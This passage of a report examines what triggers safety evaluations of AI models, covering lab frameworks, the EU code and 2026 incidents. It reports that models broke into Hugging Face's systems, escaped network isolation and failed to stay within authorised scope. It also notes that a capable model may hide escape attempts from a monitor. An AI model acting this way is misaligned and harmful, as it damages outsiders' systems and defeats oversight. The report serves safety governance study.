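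A stricter alternative is to approve a fixed list of configurations. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tests a list of configurations before the first update, and the system never adopts any others. Nobody can mislabel a change, because each configuration is either on the approved list or not. But this is practical only when a team can list the options, and a system prompt has too many possible wordings to list.

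None of these rules helps with a change that nobody submits, such as when an outside provider replaces the model behind an application. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the affected agent until it passes a new validation, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk tiers. A pharmacy that relied on its assistant would then need a fallback, such as staff who can answer the questions.

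## When frontier labs require a full evaluation

The companies that build the most capable models set their own rules for which changes need the most testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to checking its models for them.

These frameworks cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A wrong dose for one pharmacy customer is far below that threshold, and so is sycophancy. OpenAI issued this version on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and the framework didn't require a sycophancy test.

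### What triggers a closer look

| Framework | Gets the fuller analysis | Can rely on less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | All public models, every three to six months; sooner for a model that is significantly more capable | Similar models, which can share one analysis |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Models whose automated test scores suggest a dangerous ability, or that an internal committee wants to examine | Models whose scores stay low; most smaller or fine-tuned copies of a model already judged safe enough |
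| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The first public release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | Other later versions |

OpenAI tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at Critical could create a new kind of threat. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already dealt with. OpenAI gives four examples:

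- every frontier model it plans to release;
- any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or adding major features;
- a small update that turns out to bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

The last example is slightly circular, because OpenAI can only discover an unexpected gain by testing the update. OpenAI therefore needs a lightweight test even for updates that the framework may not cover.

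OpenAI puts every covered model through automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. To make a mistaken pass less likely, OpenAI runs the automated tests with the model at its highest settings, in a version that almost never refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might get out of it.

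If a model is below High, a footnote ordinarily exempts from further safety measures any versions that OpenAI has fine-tuned, distilled (trained to imitate the original) or quantised (stored with less precise numbers). The exemption is reasonable for abilities, since a compressed copy is unlikely to contain more information about weapons than the original, but less so for behaviour, because fine-tuning on insecure code made models behave maliciously without making them more capable.

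Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on scheduled Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. A new release doesn't need its own report. If Anthropic published reports in January and July, a slightly improved model released in February could be in use for nearly five months before a report covered it. A public model that Anthropic judges "significantly more capable" than any it has analysed needs a separate analysis when it comes out. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic reaching that conclusion, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

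Google DeepMind's version 3.0 also left the company to decide what words like "meaningful" meant. Version 3.1 replaced version 3.0 in April 2026. Zhu (2026) compares successive safety frameworks in *Silent Revision* and counts 27 material changes between the two versions. Ten strengthened a commitment, six weakened one and eleven were additions.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a numerical trigger based on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods:

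effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the method

If a company doubles the computing power and also finds a method that gets the same result from half as much, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4.

Under Anthropic's old rule, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if its results on automated tests in risky fields corresponded to at least a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last model assessed that way. It also needed one after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, which Anthropic counted in months because it had no good way to measure their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order an assessment at any time. Splitting an upgrade into small steps wouldn't have avoided the fourfold threshold, since three 1.6-fold rises make a 4.1-fold rise.

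The six-month limit may have mattered more in practice than the fourfold one. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold rise in effective compute. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would have required an assessment first. The fourfold limit would have come first only if effective compute grew more than 16-fold a year, so it mainly served to catch sudden jumps.

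Requiring full evaluations too often can also make each one worse. Anthropic (2026) records that it originally set the interval between evaluations at three months, and that it once finished its evaluations three days late because it wanted to improve them. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

Version 3.0 replaced both limits with the Risk Reports and the separate analyses of significantly more capable models. Zhu found that Anthropic's announcement gives the new schedule but doesn't mention that the fourfold trigger was removed. One advantage of the new wording is that Anthropic can apply it to a model that becomes dangerous after little extra training. But a company under pressure to release can argue about "significantly" more easily than about a factor of four. Outsiders could rarely have checked the old number either, because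 that required Anthropic's test results or details of its training.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, dropped a numerical criterion, as Anthropic did. It used to aim for quarterly evaluations, or earlier ones if a model's performance had increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced that criterion with separate ones for context, use and impact, according to its press release.

### Loosened triggers that the changelogs leave out

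Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed, such as a changelog or blog post, and together contained 392 material changes. A reader of the accounts alone couldn't have identified 64% of these changes, including 34% where the account named only the general subject. The share was 60% for changes to triggers and thresholds.

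Some of these changes affect which models get evaluated, or what counts as passing:

- OpenAI's exemption for fine-tuned and distilled models doesn't appear in its twelve-item changelog.
- Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the example and compared progress with "historical rates". The announcement described such definitions as sharpened.
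- Meta replaced the file of its 2025 framework without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones.
- xAI had required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK before it deployed a system. In June 2026 it substituted a general criterion without a number, and it published no account of the revision.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Companies failed to identify 70% of these in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. If a vague mention counts as disclosure, the figures fall to 33% and 30%, so most of the difference comes from companies describing the first group more vaguely.

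The percentages are rough. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. The models used as a check often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change, but their totals differed from Zhu's by only a few points. The individual examples are more reliable because Zhu prints the old and new wording side by side.

A loosened trigger can affect every later model that the old one would have caught. A company that sorts its changes by risk should therefore put changes to the trigger itself in the highest tier. Similarly, the FDA generally reviews changes to a medical device maker's authorised change plan. AI companies don't need a regulator's approval to change their frameworks, but Zhu notes that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material modification.

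### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, which is voluntary and gives signatories a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

Under the code, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It also runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it defines for itself. These can be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or changes that give the model more users, more computing power per answer, or new tools and permissions. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

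A developer may do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It makes this judgement separately for each risk, and broadly has to show three things:

1. The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the old model on quick tests of the relevant abilities, apart from a negligible margin.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would be expected to raise the risk.

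The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk. Unlike OpenAI's footnote, the third condition covers behaviour, but it depends on what the developer knows. A company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code and tested only its abilities might find no increase in them and know of no other difference.

Each model also has a Model Report, in which the developer explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer has to update the report if that explanation no longer holds, for example after more training, new tools or a serious incident. If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer has to finish the update before putting the change on the market. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

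Under these rules, a new permission can matter as much as new weights, but the rules cover only large-scale dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has risk tiers for the four dangers that the code specifies: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Letting a shop's AI assistant issue larger refunds would not normally affect any of these.

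Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Because the Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, a company that departs from the code can still try to show that it meets its legal duties another way.

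Companies that sign must also review their own frameworks every year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog. Zhu points out that a vague changelog would satisfy this rule, and proposes requiring companies to list every changed commitment and say whether each was strengthened or weakened.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI made three decisions in 2026 that test how well its written triggers work. The first came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on its next model, Astra, wherever that work didn't meet its strengthened controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August that it had also stopped some training for two weeks and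 was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

None of the framework's four examples of a covered deployment mentions incidents. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working, which fits what happened, but that promise applies only after something has gone wrong.

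The second decision, the release of GPT-6 Astra, is the best evidence for capability triggers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary signs that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested further and confirmed this on 1 September, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

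OpenAI's tests detected the danger before release, but its rules for responding were incomplete. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. The framework doesn't specify them, because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. When signs of that level appeared in August 2026, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. A release gate needs a response prepared for each possible result, or the people in charge will have to design one while the release of a finished model is on hold.

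OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A test of hacking ability wouldn't reveal this, because a model's capability doesn't determine whether it respects its limits. Under the framework, OpenAI examines such behaviour closely mainly after a model's abilities cross a threshold. That order works for a successor to Astra, but it could miss a weaker model that ignores its instructions.

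The decision also shows that a gate can stop a commercially important release. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the tests for outsiders to tell how badly the model did or what it would need to do to pass.

### Harm during testing and internal use

In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the companies developing them during testing and internal use. Developers usually treat these stages as safe because no customers are involved.

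The Hugging Face breach happened during testing. In a second case, on 20 September, a model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Axios reports that models from other leading companies had also escaped their safeguards during tests.

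The number of users is a fair measure of exposure for a chatbot but a poor one for an agent, because the people at risk are those whose systems the agent can reach. Even an agent with no users can damage a stranger's server, so starting with a small group of users does nothing to limit this kind of harm. To limit it, developers have to restrict the agent's network access and permissions before the first test.

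The written triggers only partly cover these stages. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only employees use, and requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It also allows the company to assess a model during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk. But an ordinary test run may not count as a deployment or as a stage chosen for assessment. Anthropic's 30-day limit is a deadline for publishing an analysis, and an agent could do harm on its first day of use, before that analysis is due.

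Nobody has published the number of test runs behind these incidents, so it isn't possible to calculate a failure rate per run. That rate may be very low, but a single failure can do more damage when the agent is more capable.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, it relies most on containment and trains frontier models without live internet access. Later, when employees can connect a model to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. It has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or program must first detect the problem.

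Cutting off a model's internet access makes research safer but less realistic. The calculator-hacking forecast in Deployment Simulation was badly wrong partly because the simulated product differed from the real one. Similarly, a model that has never had live internet access may behave differently once it gets it. The first days of internal use are therefore also a test, and they call for few permissions and close monitoring.

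### Safety cases, cost and delay

In its November account, OpenAI also says that it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. If a developer needs a safety case before training can continue, work stops unless the argument is good, whereas an ordinary test stops work only if the result is bad.

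A safety case has a clear advantage for severe failures that are too rare to appear in tests, because it can combine a clean test result with evidence about containment, permissions and monitoring. The argument is weaker if these protections can fail together. For example, a model skilled enough to break out of its test environment may also be better at hiding the attempt from a monitor.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases, but argues that they let it proceed with more confidence.

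Reviews can also save time by preventing stoppages. If each review took two days and reviews prevented one 11-day stoppage in every five training runs, five reviews would take ten days and save eleven. The length of the stoppage is real, but the other numbers are invented. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the owner of any system an agent breaks into. Counting that harm, a review could be worthwhile even if it took more time than it saved.

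Anthropic raises the harder objection that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. In 2026 it gave this as its reason for dropping its promise to keep strong safeguards regardless of what others did. OpenAI's framework likewise allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The argument is strongest for long pauses in developing new models. It is much weaker for a few days' review before an agent gets network access, because such a short delay is unlikely to make a company lose its position.

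Who decides whether a safety case is good enough also matters. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of an adequate argument, and would prefer third parties to judge. Its policy guarantees an outside review in two cases. The first is when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" "a very high bar". The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, asks for a review, which may be private. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

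Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. As with other risk-based testing, these requirements can be too weak if the company underestimates the risk. In July, OpenAI strengthened its controls on testing only after a test showed that it had done so.
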